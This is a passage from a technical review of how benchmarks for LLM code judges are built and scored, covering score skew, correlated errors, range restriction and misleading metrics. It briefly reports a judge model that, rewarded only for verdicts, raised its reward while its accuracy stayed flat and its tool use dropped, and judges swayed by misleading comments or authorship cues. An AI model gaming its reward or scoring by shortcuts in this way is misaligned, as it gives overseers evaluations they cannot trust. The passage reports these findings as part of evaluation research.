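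*X-Coder* treats GPT-5-High's lowest results as a sign of faulty problems, which have ambiguous or unsolvable descriptions or tests with wrong answers. If that is right, some of the few low-scoring programs score low because their problems are faulty, and a judge that approves of them may be correct.

Every model scores lower on harder tasks. *PROBE* (2026), which presents the collection that Nogueira and colleagues drew on, reports one-try success rates of 39 to 77% on the easiest problems, depending on the model, and 2 to 20% on the hardest. A benchmark built from these models' solutions to hard problems would be skewed toward bad code.

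Two studies of newer models found many middling results. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, for 581 problems. It succeeded on about 57% of them in each of three runs. It succeeded on 35% in all three runs and on 76% in at least one, so for 41% of the problems it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

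*ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild whole programs from scratch. The median run passed 32% of the tests, and apart from an initial spike, the share passed was spread roughly evenly over about 1,800 runs. This is probably because the tasks are large. Whether a short function works often depends on a single idea, but a large program has many features that can work or fail separately, so partial success is normal.

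### Different models make the same mistakes

The faulty programs that do get into a benchmark may have only a few distinct faults between them. One way to avoid this would be to use several generators, provided that they fail in different ways. Nogueira and colleagues set out to test that. If two programs fail F_i and F_j of T tests, and the failures are unrelated, the expected number of tests that both fail is

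E = F_i · F_j / T

The score Z is the actual number of shared failures minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation. Z is 0 when the two numbers are equal. With ten tests, two programs that each fail three should share 0.9 failures by chance. If they fail the same three, Z is 3, the highest value possible with ten tests.

Each problem had ten ordinary tests, on which the average Z was 2.04. About two thirds of the pairs overlapped more than chance could plausibly explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average Z was 3.39. Some of that rise occurs because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the maximum Z grows with the number of tests. Programs by the same model overlapped most, but programs by different models still overlapped far more than expected by chance.

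Counting failed tests can make the faults look more varied than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs. For a problem about whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring how the values were arranged. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they counted step by step where a direct formula exists. Four of the 12 models wrote 209 of those programs, and the strongest model wrote none.

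Newer coding agents, which can run and revise their own code, share mistakes as well. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently implemented the same specification for a missile-defence program. They replaced the programmers with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, working in five agent systems and three languages. Of the 48 programs that passed an initial screen, 21 failed at least once on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21 programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

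Most of the failures came from the same geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13, so a program with this fault can report that the points don't fit when they do. A judge benchmark built from these programs would have 21 faulty examples, but it would mostly test whether a judge can recognize this one mistake.

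It is less clear whether shared mistakes become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers general question sets and résumé rating, found that two accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer than two inaccurate ones. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse in code, where the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. The first study measured whether models gave the same wrong answer and the second whether they failed the same tests, and the evidence from code is more relevant here. But a strong model's own failures were still very similar from one sample to the next, so a benchmark that relies on a single strong generator still contains a narrow range of failures.

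### Filters and weak tests enlarge the top class

Benchmark makers can add as much skew as the generator did, for example by removing code that doesn't run. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed the basic checks, because they considered them failed attempts that would add noise to their measures of diversity. This raised the share of fully correct programs from 40% to 68%.

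Weak tests have a similar effect, because they give faulty programs the top score. Ron and colleagues screened 69 programs with 200 random inputs each. They excluded 21 (12 agents never delivered the required file, five programs crashed and four gave wrong output), and the other 48 passed all 200 tests. A benchmark that kept only those 48 and took its true scores from this screen would rate them all correct, but the million-input run showed that only 27 were free of detectable faults. Although the screen was fairly thorough, it missed the rest because they fail so rarely. For example, a program that goes wrong on 419 of a million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

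Neither team was building a judge benchmark, so these figures show how much such steps can matter but not how often makers of judge benchmarks take them. Existing tests can be too weak. In CoderEval, an empty function passed the tests for nine problems.

Selection can also happen when human reviewers have little time. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models build the same Python project three times each. They sent developers only one version per model, chosen mainly by the number of tests passed. The nine versions passed an average of 2.9 of the seven tests, and the models' best versions averaged 4.

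### The scoring standard

Szych and Schwerk's nine programs also show how much depends on what the score measures. The prompts asked for production-ready code to work out an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. SonarQube, a tool that checks code against fixed rules without running it, gave all nine programs an A for security, reliability and maintainability. But only two ran without help. After the researchers fixed the errors that stopped the others from running, the nine programs each passed between 0 and 5 of the seven tests. The set's S is 0 when scored by SonarQube's grades and 0.73 when scored by the number of tests passed.

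The strongest models of late 2026 can solve nearly all the tasks in older coding tests, so simply asking them for solutions would give a benchmark almost only working programs. FrontierCode is stricter because it also rejects working changes that are badly written. If about half of a model's changes met that standard, a benchmark that labeled them only "merge" or "reject" would have almost no skew.

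Such a benchmark might still have few seriously broken programs. METR's maintainers rejected some changes only because they were badly written, and on AXIOMBench's scale a change that works but needs cleaning up scores 3 or 4. If most of the model's rejected changes were of this kind, very few programs would score from 0 to 2, and the benchmark would barely test whether a judge can recognise code that doesn't work.

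Skew therefore depends on the generator, the tasks and the scoring standard, and changing any of the three can remove or reverse it. This also applies to AXIOMBench, whose tasks Wang and colleagues took from four collections they describe as challenging, including the hard problems of LiveCodeBench. They used inexpensive 2025 models, with reasoning switched off, to alter the programs. The same models might well have produced many failures if they had simply been asked to solve those tasks.

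## What an uneven score distribution does to a judge's results

A skew in the scores, whatever its cause, changes the results of every judge tested on the benchmark. The invented benchmark of 100 programs, with 60 at the top score and only seven faulty, shows how large the changes can be. An even distribution can also mislead, as shown by results from AXIOMBench, where Wang and colleagues spread the scores almost evenly.

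### Accuracy

A script that calls every program correct would be 93% accurate on the invented benchmark. Graded scores don't prevent a judge from doing well without examining the code. A judge that gives every program a 5 matches the true score 60% of the time, comes within one point 85% of the time, and is off by 0.64 points on average. A judge that examines each program but always misses by one point has an average error of 1, so it looks worse. If the true scores were evenly spread, always answering 5 would match only 20% of them and be off by 2 points on average.

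Accuracy is a weighted average of two abilities:

accuracy = w · (share of working programs passed) + (1 − w) · (share of faulty programs caught)

When 93% of the programs in a benchmark work, passing an additional 1% of the working programs raises a judge's accuracy as much as catching an additional 13% of the faulty ones. Accuracy on a benchmark skewed this way therefore mostly measures how rarely the judge rejects working programs.

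Current models differ widely in how often they reject correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, but all except one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. On the invented benchmark, two judges with the lowest and highest of those rejection rates would have accuracies of 98% and 45%, even if each caught 97% of faults.

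Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to a judge's ability to pass working programs and its ability to catch faulty ones, which removes the advantage of always answering "working". A judge that always gives this answer passes all the working programs and catches none of the faulty ones, so it scores 50% on any benchmark.

### Range restriction

When researchers measure correlation, a judge can't benefit from a skew by giving every program the same score, because correlation is undefined if one set of scores never varies. But correlation shrinks when the true scores are close together, an effect called range restriction.

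The standard example is an entrance exam. If a university admits the top 200 of 500 applicants, it can compare exam results with later grades only for those 200. They all did well in the exam, so their results vary less than those of the full 500, which lowers the correlation with grades. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* mentions that the psychologist Cyril Burt long ago called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people who passed it.

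In a judge benchmark, the true scores correspond to the exam results and the judge's scores to the later grades. If r is the correlation on a wide spread of true scores, the correlation on a narrower spread is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the narrow spread divided by that of the wide one. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean.) Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the same formula in reverse, for estimating the wide-range correlation from the narrow one, and credit it to Thorndike.

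The standard deviation of the true scores is 1.41 for an even spread over five scores and 0.96 for the invented benchmark, so their ratio, u, is 0.68. A judge whose correlation with the true scores is 0.70 on the even spread would get about 0.56 on the invented benchmark, because its errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect get smaller. If the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the judge's scores on the even spread is 1, then 0.49 of it (r²) follows the true scores and 0.51 is noise. On the invented benchmark, the first part is multiplied by u², which reduces it to 0.23, while the noise stays at 0.51. The true scores then account for 0.23 out of 0.74, or 31% of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of 0.31, which is 0.56.

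The formula assumes that the judge's average score rises linearly with the true score, and that its scores scatter equally at every level. A code judge may break both assumptions. In the invented benchmark, 85 of the 100 programs score 4 or 5, and the judges that Wang and colleagues tested could barely tell excellent code from working code that needed tidying. For a judge like that, the correlation would fall below 0.56. Because the assumptions may fail, it is also risky to run the formula in reverse to correct a published result, since the set has hardly any bad programs to show how the judge scores them.

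Range restriction can also occur at the low end. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o and two people graded several models' answers to open questions from Japanese school tests. Across models, the accuracies based on GPT-4o's grades and on the human grades correlated at 0.90 in science, 0.60 in maths and almost 0 in Japanese. The paper partly attributes the last result to range restriction, since the human graders gave the models similar accuracies of around 25%. But only four questions tested Japanese, so chance may explain as much of this result as the narrow range does.

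### Too few severe errors

If a judge catches five of the invented benchmark's seven faulty programs, its observed detection rate is 71%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method because the sample is small, is 36 to 92%. The judge could therefore miss most faults or catch nearly all of them. Even a judge that catches all seven has an interval of 65 to 100%. Only two programs have the lowest score, and a judge that catches both could have a true detection rate as low as 34% for programs with that score.

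With an even spread, 40 of the 100 programs would be faulty. A judge that caught 29 of them would have nearly the same detection rate, 72.5%, with an interval of 57 to 84%. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side requires roughly 310 faulty programs. A benchmark with the invented distribution would need around 4,500 programs to include that many.

The shortage also affects correlation. The seven faulty programs score so far below the mean of 4.36 that they account for 54% of the variance in the true scores. A judge's correlation therefore depends heavily on how it scores those seven.

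### The judges and metrics tested on AXIOMBench

AXIOMBench avoids this shortage, because exactly half of its 1,962 programs are faulty. Wang and colleagues used it to test three kinds of judge, each running on DeepSeek-V3.1 and on Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning switched off:

- ICE-Score is a single prompt that takes the model through a fixed list of evaluation steps and asks for a score.
- CodeJudge has the model list the faults it finds, then score the program on the basis of that list.
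- CodeVisionary, the agent introduced with the benchmark of the same name, runs the code and other tools before several copies of the model negotiate a score.

They also tested ChrF++, CodeBLEU and edit similarity, three metrics that compare a program's text with that of a reference program. Edit similarity reflects how many changes would turn one text into the other.

ICE-Score with DeepSeek-V3.1 had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.650 with the true scores over all 1,962 programs. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, its correlation was 0.69 for Python, 0.59 for C++ and 0.65 for Java. CodeVisionary with the same model had correlations nearly as high for Python and C++, but only 0.43 for Java. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because the agent has to set up a working environment for each program, which fails more often in Java.

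The extra steps also made the scores less repeatable. Wang and colleagues ran the Gemini judges five times on each program in one part of the benchmark. CodeVisionary gave the same score all five times for 29 to 38% of the programs, depending on the language, compared with 52 to 61% for ICE-Score and 64 to 81% for CodeJudge. This variation adds to the noise in the range-restriction formula, so it would lower CodeVisionary's correlation further on a benchmark with a narrower spread.

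### How the 0-point programs raise correlations

The 1,962 programs include 330 with a true score of 0, each written for an unrelated task. Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlations on the other 1,632 programs. Leaving out the 330 reduces the standard deviation of true scores from 1.65 to 1.35, so u is 0.82. The range-restriction formula then predicts how far the correlations should fall because of the narrower spread alone. These predictions are approximate because the formula is for linear rather than rank correlation.

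| Judge or metric | All 1,962 programs | Without the 0-point programs | Predicted from the narrower spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.650 | 0.401 | 0.57 |
| CodeVisionary, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.615 | 0.492 | 0.54 |
| ChrF++ | 0.462 | 0.133 | 0.39 |

The narrower spread explains about 0.08 of the 0.25 that ICE-Score lost and about 0.07 of the 0.33 that ChrF++ lost. Most of the rest comes from how easy the 0-point programs are to score. A program that sorts a list is plainly wrong for a task about parsing dates, and its text will have little in common with the reference program. ICE-Score's mean scores with and without the 0-point programs imply that it gave nearly all of them a 0.

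A judge can get a respectable correlation just by recognising these programs. If it gave all 330 a 0 and every other program a 3, its rank correlation with the true scores would be 0.66, slightly higher than ICE-Score's, although it couldn't tell a broken program from a perfect one among the rest. If it instead gave the other 1,632 programs random scores from 1 to 5, its correlation would be about 0.43, only a little lower than ChrF++'s.

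CodeVisionary with DeepSeek-V3.1 was weak at recognising the 0-point programs, so its score fell less when they were removed. The formula predicts about 0.08 of its 0.12 fall. ICE-Score is ahead on the full benchmark, but CodeVisionary is clearly ahead when only programs that at least attempt the right task are included. The second comparison matters more when choosing a judge to review patches, because few patches are for an entirely different task.

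Researchers in machine translation met the same problem earlier. They test a metric by checking whether it ranks translation systems as people do, and *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) points out that almost any metric can correctly place a system much worse than the rest. One such outlier can give a metric a high correlation with human rankings even if it ranks the other systems badly. In grammar correction, *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) traces the effect to a single entry, the original text with no corrections. People rank it last, and so do most of the metrics that count edits, which raises the correlations.

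That paper also reports the opposite change, in which adding two sets of very fluent rewrites, one of them by GPT-3.5, sharply lowered the overall correlations. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that translation metrics also agree less with people when only the best or most similar systems remain. A benchmark skewed toward good code resembles that case, while one with many irrelevant programs resembles the case with the uncorrected text.

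Leaving out the easy cases can hide a fault, such as a judge's inability to recognise an irrelevant program. Removing outlier systems even raised the correlations for some languages, and *Tangled up in BLEU* advises against reporting only the correlation without outliers. Wang and colleagues found the effect by reporting both figures.

ChrF++ can also be a good metric on other data. On the twelve-model dataset, which has no deliberately mismatched programs, Wang, Guo and colleagues found that its rank correlation with human scores was 0.64 for newly written functions, compared with 0.55 for a plain GPT-4o prompt. For translations between programming languages, ChrF++'s correlation was only 0.31. They attribute the better result to the function-writing tasks, which mostly required the right calls to existing code, so a good answer looked much like the reference. On AXIOMBench, a fault may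 change only a few characters of a good program, so the score from a metric that compares text will hardly change.

### Harsh scoring

The even spread of scores on AXIOMBench also made it easy to see how harsh the judges were. Excluding 0-point programs, their mean scores were 19.9 to 52.9% below the true mean. The first version of the paper also reports precision and recall on a simpler question, whether each program works. Recall is the share of faulty programs that the judge catches, and precision is the share of its fault reports that are right. Half of the programs work, so these figures are enough to calculate how many working programs each judge passed.

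| Judge | Model | Faulty programs caught | Working programs passed | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85% | 52% | 0.40 |
| ICE-Score | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% | 38% | 0.36 |
| CodeJudge | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99% | 11% | 0.22 |
| CodeJudge | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 99% | 19% | 0.29 |
| CodeVisionary | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96% | 43% | 0.46 |
| CodeVisionary | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 96% | 40% | 0.43 |

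CodeJudge with DeepSeek-V3.1 caught almost every faulty program, but mainly because it rejected almost everything.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models score harshly because developers train them to be helpful, which could lead a model to look for something to correct. They didn't test this, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Their results suggest that the prompt matters too. The true mean score over all 1,962 programs was 2.45. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.96 with ICE-Score's prompt and 1.42 with CodeJudge's, where the model has to list faults first. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 1.53 and 1.16.

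Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models decide whether programs met a written requirement. A short prompt asked only for yes or no, while a longer one also asked the model to explain and fix any fault. By Farrag's calculation from their results, the models rejected 41.9% of correct programs with the short prompt and 60.7% with the longer one.

Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Under the original scoring, these models rejected 14.9% of the correct programs with the short prompt and 20.3% with the long one. The long prompt again led to more rejections, but the newer models rejected a much smaller share of correct programs than the older ones had.

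Many of the remaining rejections were right. The original tests for one of the three sets of programs never ran their own checks, so any program that loaded passed. Farrag ran stronger tests on the programs, then looked for inputs on which the "correct" programs failed. Farrag confirmed 39 new cases in which the program was faulty, and in 29 of those a model that rejected the program had named the defect. With corrected labels, the rejection rates fell to 3.7% for the short prompt and 5.9% for the long one. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

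Errors in the true scores could also explain some of the judges' harshness on AXIOMBench. The expert who settled the final scores compared each program with the version it was made from, which already counted as ready to ship. A judge sees only the program and may take points off for a weakness that both versions share. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but it's unlikely to explain why CodeJudge rejected so many programs that passed their tests.

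Crupi and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that judges were more likely to overrate code by language models than code by people, and they suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. This explanation doesn't fit AXIOMBench well, because DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash were among the models that rewrote its programs, so the code should have looked familiar to them.

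Judges aren't always harsh, either. On the twelve-model dataset, the best judges' scores were distributed much like the human scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave higher scores on average than human raters.

### When F1 hides a failure

Most of the judges had a high Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for spotting programs not worth repairing, but an MCC of only 0.05 to 0.15 for recognising flaws in code quality. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the judges could tell a program that needed a small fix from one that needed major restructuring, every MCC was below 0.10.

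The code-quality results looked much better in another common measure, F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the first version of the paper, ICE-Score with DeepSeek-V3.1 had an F1 of 0.797 on code quality but an MCC of only 0.107. Its recall was 99.1% and its precision 66.6%. Together, these figures imply that about 66% of the test programs had a quality flaw. A script that reported a flaw in every program would therefore have had 66% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.79. ICE-Score did almost no better, and recognised only about 4% of the flawless programs as flawless.

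F1 ignores true negatives, which here are the flawless programs that the judge correctly passes. A judge that reports flaws in every program therefore gets a high F1 score when most programs are flawed. A benchmark with evenly distributed scores can have this imbalance once researchers reduce the scores to flawed or flawless. AXIOMBench's scores were nearly even across its six-point scale, but most of its programs counted as flawed because only the top score counts as flawless.

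A harsh judge can also miss a fault that breaks the program. One altered AXIOMBench program for cleaning up phone numbers fails because it converts the text to an integer before removing the punctuation. The fix is easy, so the true score is 2. CodeJudge with Gemini-2.5-Flash flagged error messages and an edge case but missed the broken conversion, and it gave the program a 3, the score for code that works.

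### CodeVisionary's benchmark and CoNaLa

The CodeVisionary benchmark has the most uneven scores of the five compared earlier, and judges' scores on it correlate extremely weakly with human scores. *An Agent-based Evaluation Framework for Complex Code Generation* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents the same judge and benchmark, compares the CodeVisionary judge with ICE-Score, CodeJudge and a plain prompt, all using GPT-4o. The table shows their Pearson correlations with the human scores on this benchmark and on CoNaLa, the collection of short Python answers to Stack Overflow questions.

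| Judge | CodeVisionary benchmark | CoNaLa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.042 | not reported |
| ICE-Score | 0.039 | 0.655 |
| CodeJudge | 0.084 | 0.544 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.301 | 0.644 |

Range restriction probably contributes to the gap, but it can't explain all of it. On a five-point scale, a distribution with a normalised entropy (S) of 0.675 has a standard deviation of at least about 0.7, and the maximum for any distribution is 2. Even if CoNaLa's scores had that maximum spread, the formula would reduce ICE-Score's 0.655 only to about 0.30, not to 0.039.

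The figures in the first column are averages of three correlations, each calculated on the 121 answers by one model. Calculating them separately removes any differences in quality between the three models and narrows the range further. Each correlation is also imprecise because it uses only 121 answers. The 95% interval around a correlation near 0 extends about 0.18 in both directions, so the results for ICE-Score, CodeJudge and the plain prompt are barely distinguishable from 0 or from one another.

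CodeVisionary reached a correlation of 0.301 with the same human scores on the same answers, so the low spread didn't prevent a judge from doing better. Part of its advantage came from running the code. When Wang, Hu and colleagues switched that off, the correlation fell to 0.205.

Their examples show why the tasks were hard for the simpler judges. ICE-Score gave a 2 to a correct program on the grounds that Python 3.14 didn't exist. It gave the top score, 4, to a C program that wouldn't compile because a line at the start was missing. The benchmark's task descriptions are also long, averaging 1,906 characters. A judge could do worse on such tasks than on CoNaLa's simpler ones even if the two score distributions were identical.

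The raters also differed, which can matter a great deal. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with two groups of people's scores for the same summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

CoNaLa's 2,360 rated answers would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could draw samples from them with increasingly skewed scores and recalculate each judge's correlation on every sample. The tasks, raters and judges would stay the same, so any fall in the correlation would come from the skew.

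## Balancing the scores by changing models, tasks, samples and prompts

Benchmark makers can get more low-scoring programs without editing any code. They can generate many programs and discard most of the good ones, use weaker models or harder tasks, collect programs that people wrote, or ask a model for a flawed program. In all but the last case, the faults are natural defects, meaning mistakes the author made while trying to write correct code. Several of these methods also let a judge do well on the benchmark without assessing the code.

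### Generating more programs and discarding the surplus

If a share p of a generator's programs has a certain score, the average number of programs it must write to produce m of them is

m / p

In the invented benchmark from earlier, 2% of the programs have the lowest score. Makers who want 90 programs at each of the five scores have to collect about 4,500 programs (90 / 0.02) to get enough with the lowest score, with a standard deviation of about 470. About 2,700 of the 4,500 have the top score. The makers keep 450 programs and discard about 4,050.

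Generating the programs takes little effort, but each one must be tested or read before its score is known. A test suite can check 4,500 programs unattended, but two reviewers who each spent ten minutes on every program would need 1,500 hours in total.

The formula uses an average over all tasks, which can hide large differences between them. If a tenth of the tasks produce all the low-scoring programs, the 90 programs will all come from those tasks. Getting a failing program for every task is much harder. If the generator fails a task once in a thousand attempts, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one failing program, and if it never fails the task, more attempts won't help.

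CodeJudgeBench, the benchmark of paired programs, started with 1,055 contest problems and kept those for which a generator wrote both passing and failing solutions. This ruled out more than half of the problems for each generator. With five solutions per problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both kinds for 430 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 325 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 256. In 58% of these 1,011 cases, four of the five solutions passed. More attempts would have recovered some of the other problems, but a generator tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra failures don't always add new kinds of fault.

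### Mixing generators and choosing harder tasks

A weaker generator raises p. In the *X-Coder* results, GPT-5-High's scores had a normalised entropy (S) of 0.64. If half the programs came from GPT-5-High and half from DeepSeek-R1-0528, S would rise to 0.87. But GPT-5-High would have written 74% of the programs that passed every test and only 19% of those that passed fewer than a fifth, so knowing which model wrote a program would help considerably in predicting its score.

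Zhao, Luo and colleagues used a much wider mix for CodeJudge-Eval. They took 5,000 problems from the test set of APPS, which draws on programming sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode. Sixteen models, from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus down to small open models such as Llama-2-chat-7B, each wrote one Python solution per problem, giving 80,000 programs. Zhao and colleagues ran the programs on each test separately and recorded whether they passed, gave a wrong answer, crashed or exceeded the two-second limit. They counted a program that failed Python's syntax check as a compilation error.

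They then dropped problems with few tests, since a faulty program can easily pass a few tests. They kept introductory problems with more than 20 tests, interview-level problems with more than 80 and competition-level problems with more than 40. This left 457 problems and 7,312 programs. For each problem, they kept one randomly chosen program from each class of result, which reduced the set to 1,994 programs. Finally, they removed 134 supposed compilation errors that contained no code, leaving 1,860 programs in nine classes.

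| Class | Test results | Programs | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes every test | 178 | 100 |
| B | Does not compile | 172 | 4 |
| C | Some wrong answers | 456 | 20 |
| D | Some crashes | 371 | 13 |
| E | Wrong answers and crashes | 261 | 21 |
| F | Some time-outs | 100 | 8 |
| G | Wrong answers and time-outs | 205 | 13 |
| H | Crashes and time-outs | 44 | 2 |
| I | Wrong answers, crashes and time-outs | 73 | 4 |

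Each problem contributes at most one program to a class, so only 178 of the 457 problems had a passing solution. All 16 models failed the other 279. Fewer than 10% of the programs are correct, so unconstrained prompting produced mostly bad code here.

These counts give an S of 0.91 for the nine classes. Zhao and colleagues also offer a version with six classes, where S is again 0.91, and one with three (correct, does not compile, other failure), where S is 0.56. Wang and colleagues report an S of 0.785 for this benchmark, which matches none of these values, so they must have grouped or counted the programs differently.

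Zhao and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier as judges. They recommend macro F1, the average of each class's F1 score, because it gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. In the three-class version, always choosing the most common class gave 81% accuracy but a macro F1 of 30 out of 100. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 56 when the prompt included a worked example. In the nine-class version it reached 21, compared with 11 for random guessing. Most of the open models did worse than random guessing.

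Weak generators are cheap to run, but many of their faults are crude. Five of the 16 models wrote 150 of the 172 programs that don't compile, and a syntax check finds those without a judge. Hard tasks are a problem too, because if no generator solves a task, a judge can be right every time just by rejecting every solution, as it could on the 279 unsolved problems in CodeJudge-Eval.

### When a judge scores the author instead of the code

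GPT-4 wrote 100 of the 178 correct programs in CodeJudge-Eval, while only 78 of the 1,675 programs written by the other 15 models were correct. A judge that recognised GPT-4's style and called all of its programs correct and all others wrong would have a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.50 for telling working programs from faulty ones. The best judge on AXIOMBench reached 0.46 on that question by examining the code.

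Knowing every author's record would help even more. In the nine-class version, a script that gave each program its author's most common class would have 37.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 22.1. The highest scores among the 12 judges were lower on both measures, at 32.3% accuracy and a macro F1 of 20.5.

These figures show how far the data would let a judge rely on shortcuts, but not whether the 12 judges did so. A judge that has never seen the results doesn't know each author's record, but it may still favour code that looks like a strong model's work. In the updated 2026 version of CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues found that variable names and misleading comments could sway all the judges they tested.

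The risk is greater for a judge trained on such data. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on 20,000 programs, 85% of them faulty. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58%, and its use of code-testing tools fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. The shortcut here was the high share of faulty programs, but an author's recognisable style could offer a similar one.

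Researchers can test for the author shortcut by measuring a judge's agreement with the true scores separately for each generator's programs. Suppose two generators wrote equal numbers of programs, with average true scores of 2 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 each. A judge that gave every program its generator's average would have a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores over the whole benchmark. But it would give all of one generator's programs the same score, so it couldn't rank them.

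A judge that assesses the code will also have a lower correlation within each generator's programs, because their scores cover a narrower range. By the range-restriction formula, a judge with an overall correlation of 0.71 should have a correlation of about 0.58 within a single generator's programs. A much lower correlation would suggest that the judge relies on which model wrote the code.

Wang, Hu and colleagues already report correlations in this form for the CodeVisionary benchmark. CodeJudge-Eval has too few correct programs for the same test. Eleven of its 16 models wrote four or fewer correct programs, and only GPT-4 wrote large numbers of both correct and faulty ones. CodeJudge-Eval could still have reported the score of a script that predicts each program's class only from the model that wrote it, alongside the scripts it did test, such as one that always picks the most common class.

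### Pairing a passing answer with a failing one

In CodeJudgeBench, Jiang and colleagues paired answers that the same model wrote to the same problem. A judge therefore gains no advantage from recognising that a problem is hard or which model wrote the answers.

Their problems come from LiveCodeBench, which collects new contest problems to reduce the chance that models have seen them in training. The 5,352 pairs cover three kinds of work:

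- For code writing (2,103 pairs), seven models each wrote several solutions to a problem. Jiang and colleagues then picked a passing and a failing one at random.
- For code repair (2,409 pairs), three of the models received a failed solution with its error message and wrote several repairs, which the researchers tested and paired in the same way.
- For test writing (840 pairs), the same three models received a problem and a test input and predicted the correct output. Each pair has one right and one wrong prediction, for different inputs.

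Jiang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. They chose strong generators because strong models' errors are often subtle, which makes the bad answer harder to tell from the good one. Older sets of pairs often relied on weaker generators such as GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on one of these older sets, JudgeBench, which is therefore too easy to show which of the best judges is better.

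They tested 26 judges, whose average accuracies ranged from 52.9 to 82.1%, with guessing at 50%. The table shows a selection.

| Judge | Code writing | Code repair | Test writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
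| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

The top four rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3-8B, one of the smallest models in the test, beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times its size and which Meta trained specifically as a judge. No judge without this kind of reasoning averaged above 60%.

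Jiang and colleagues also report results for easy, medium and hard pairs. On code writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99% of the easy pairs and 62% of the hard ones right, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got only 37% of the hard ones right. That is worse than guessing, partly because Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if few of the leading judges got it right.

When the same model writes both programs in a pair, a judge can't use authorship to choose between them, but its accuracy still depends on which model wrote them. Given only the code, 12 judges averaged 79% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gaps between judges also changed. QwQ-32B was 15 points ahead of RM-R1-32B on Claude's pairs but only two points ahead on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting influences the judges. The differences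 may also arise because each model's pairs come from different problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have failed mainly on the harder ones and in less obvious ways. Using only problems that all three models sometimes fail would make the comparison fairer.

The main drawback of pairing is that it discards every task on which a generator always passes or always fails. With strong generators, it also leaves few badly broken programs.

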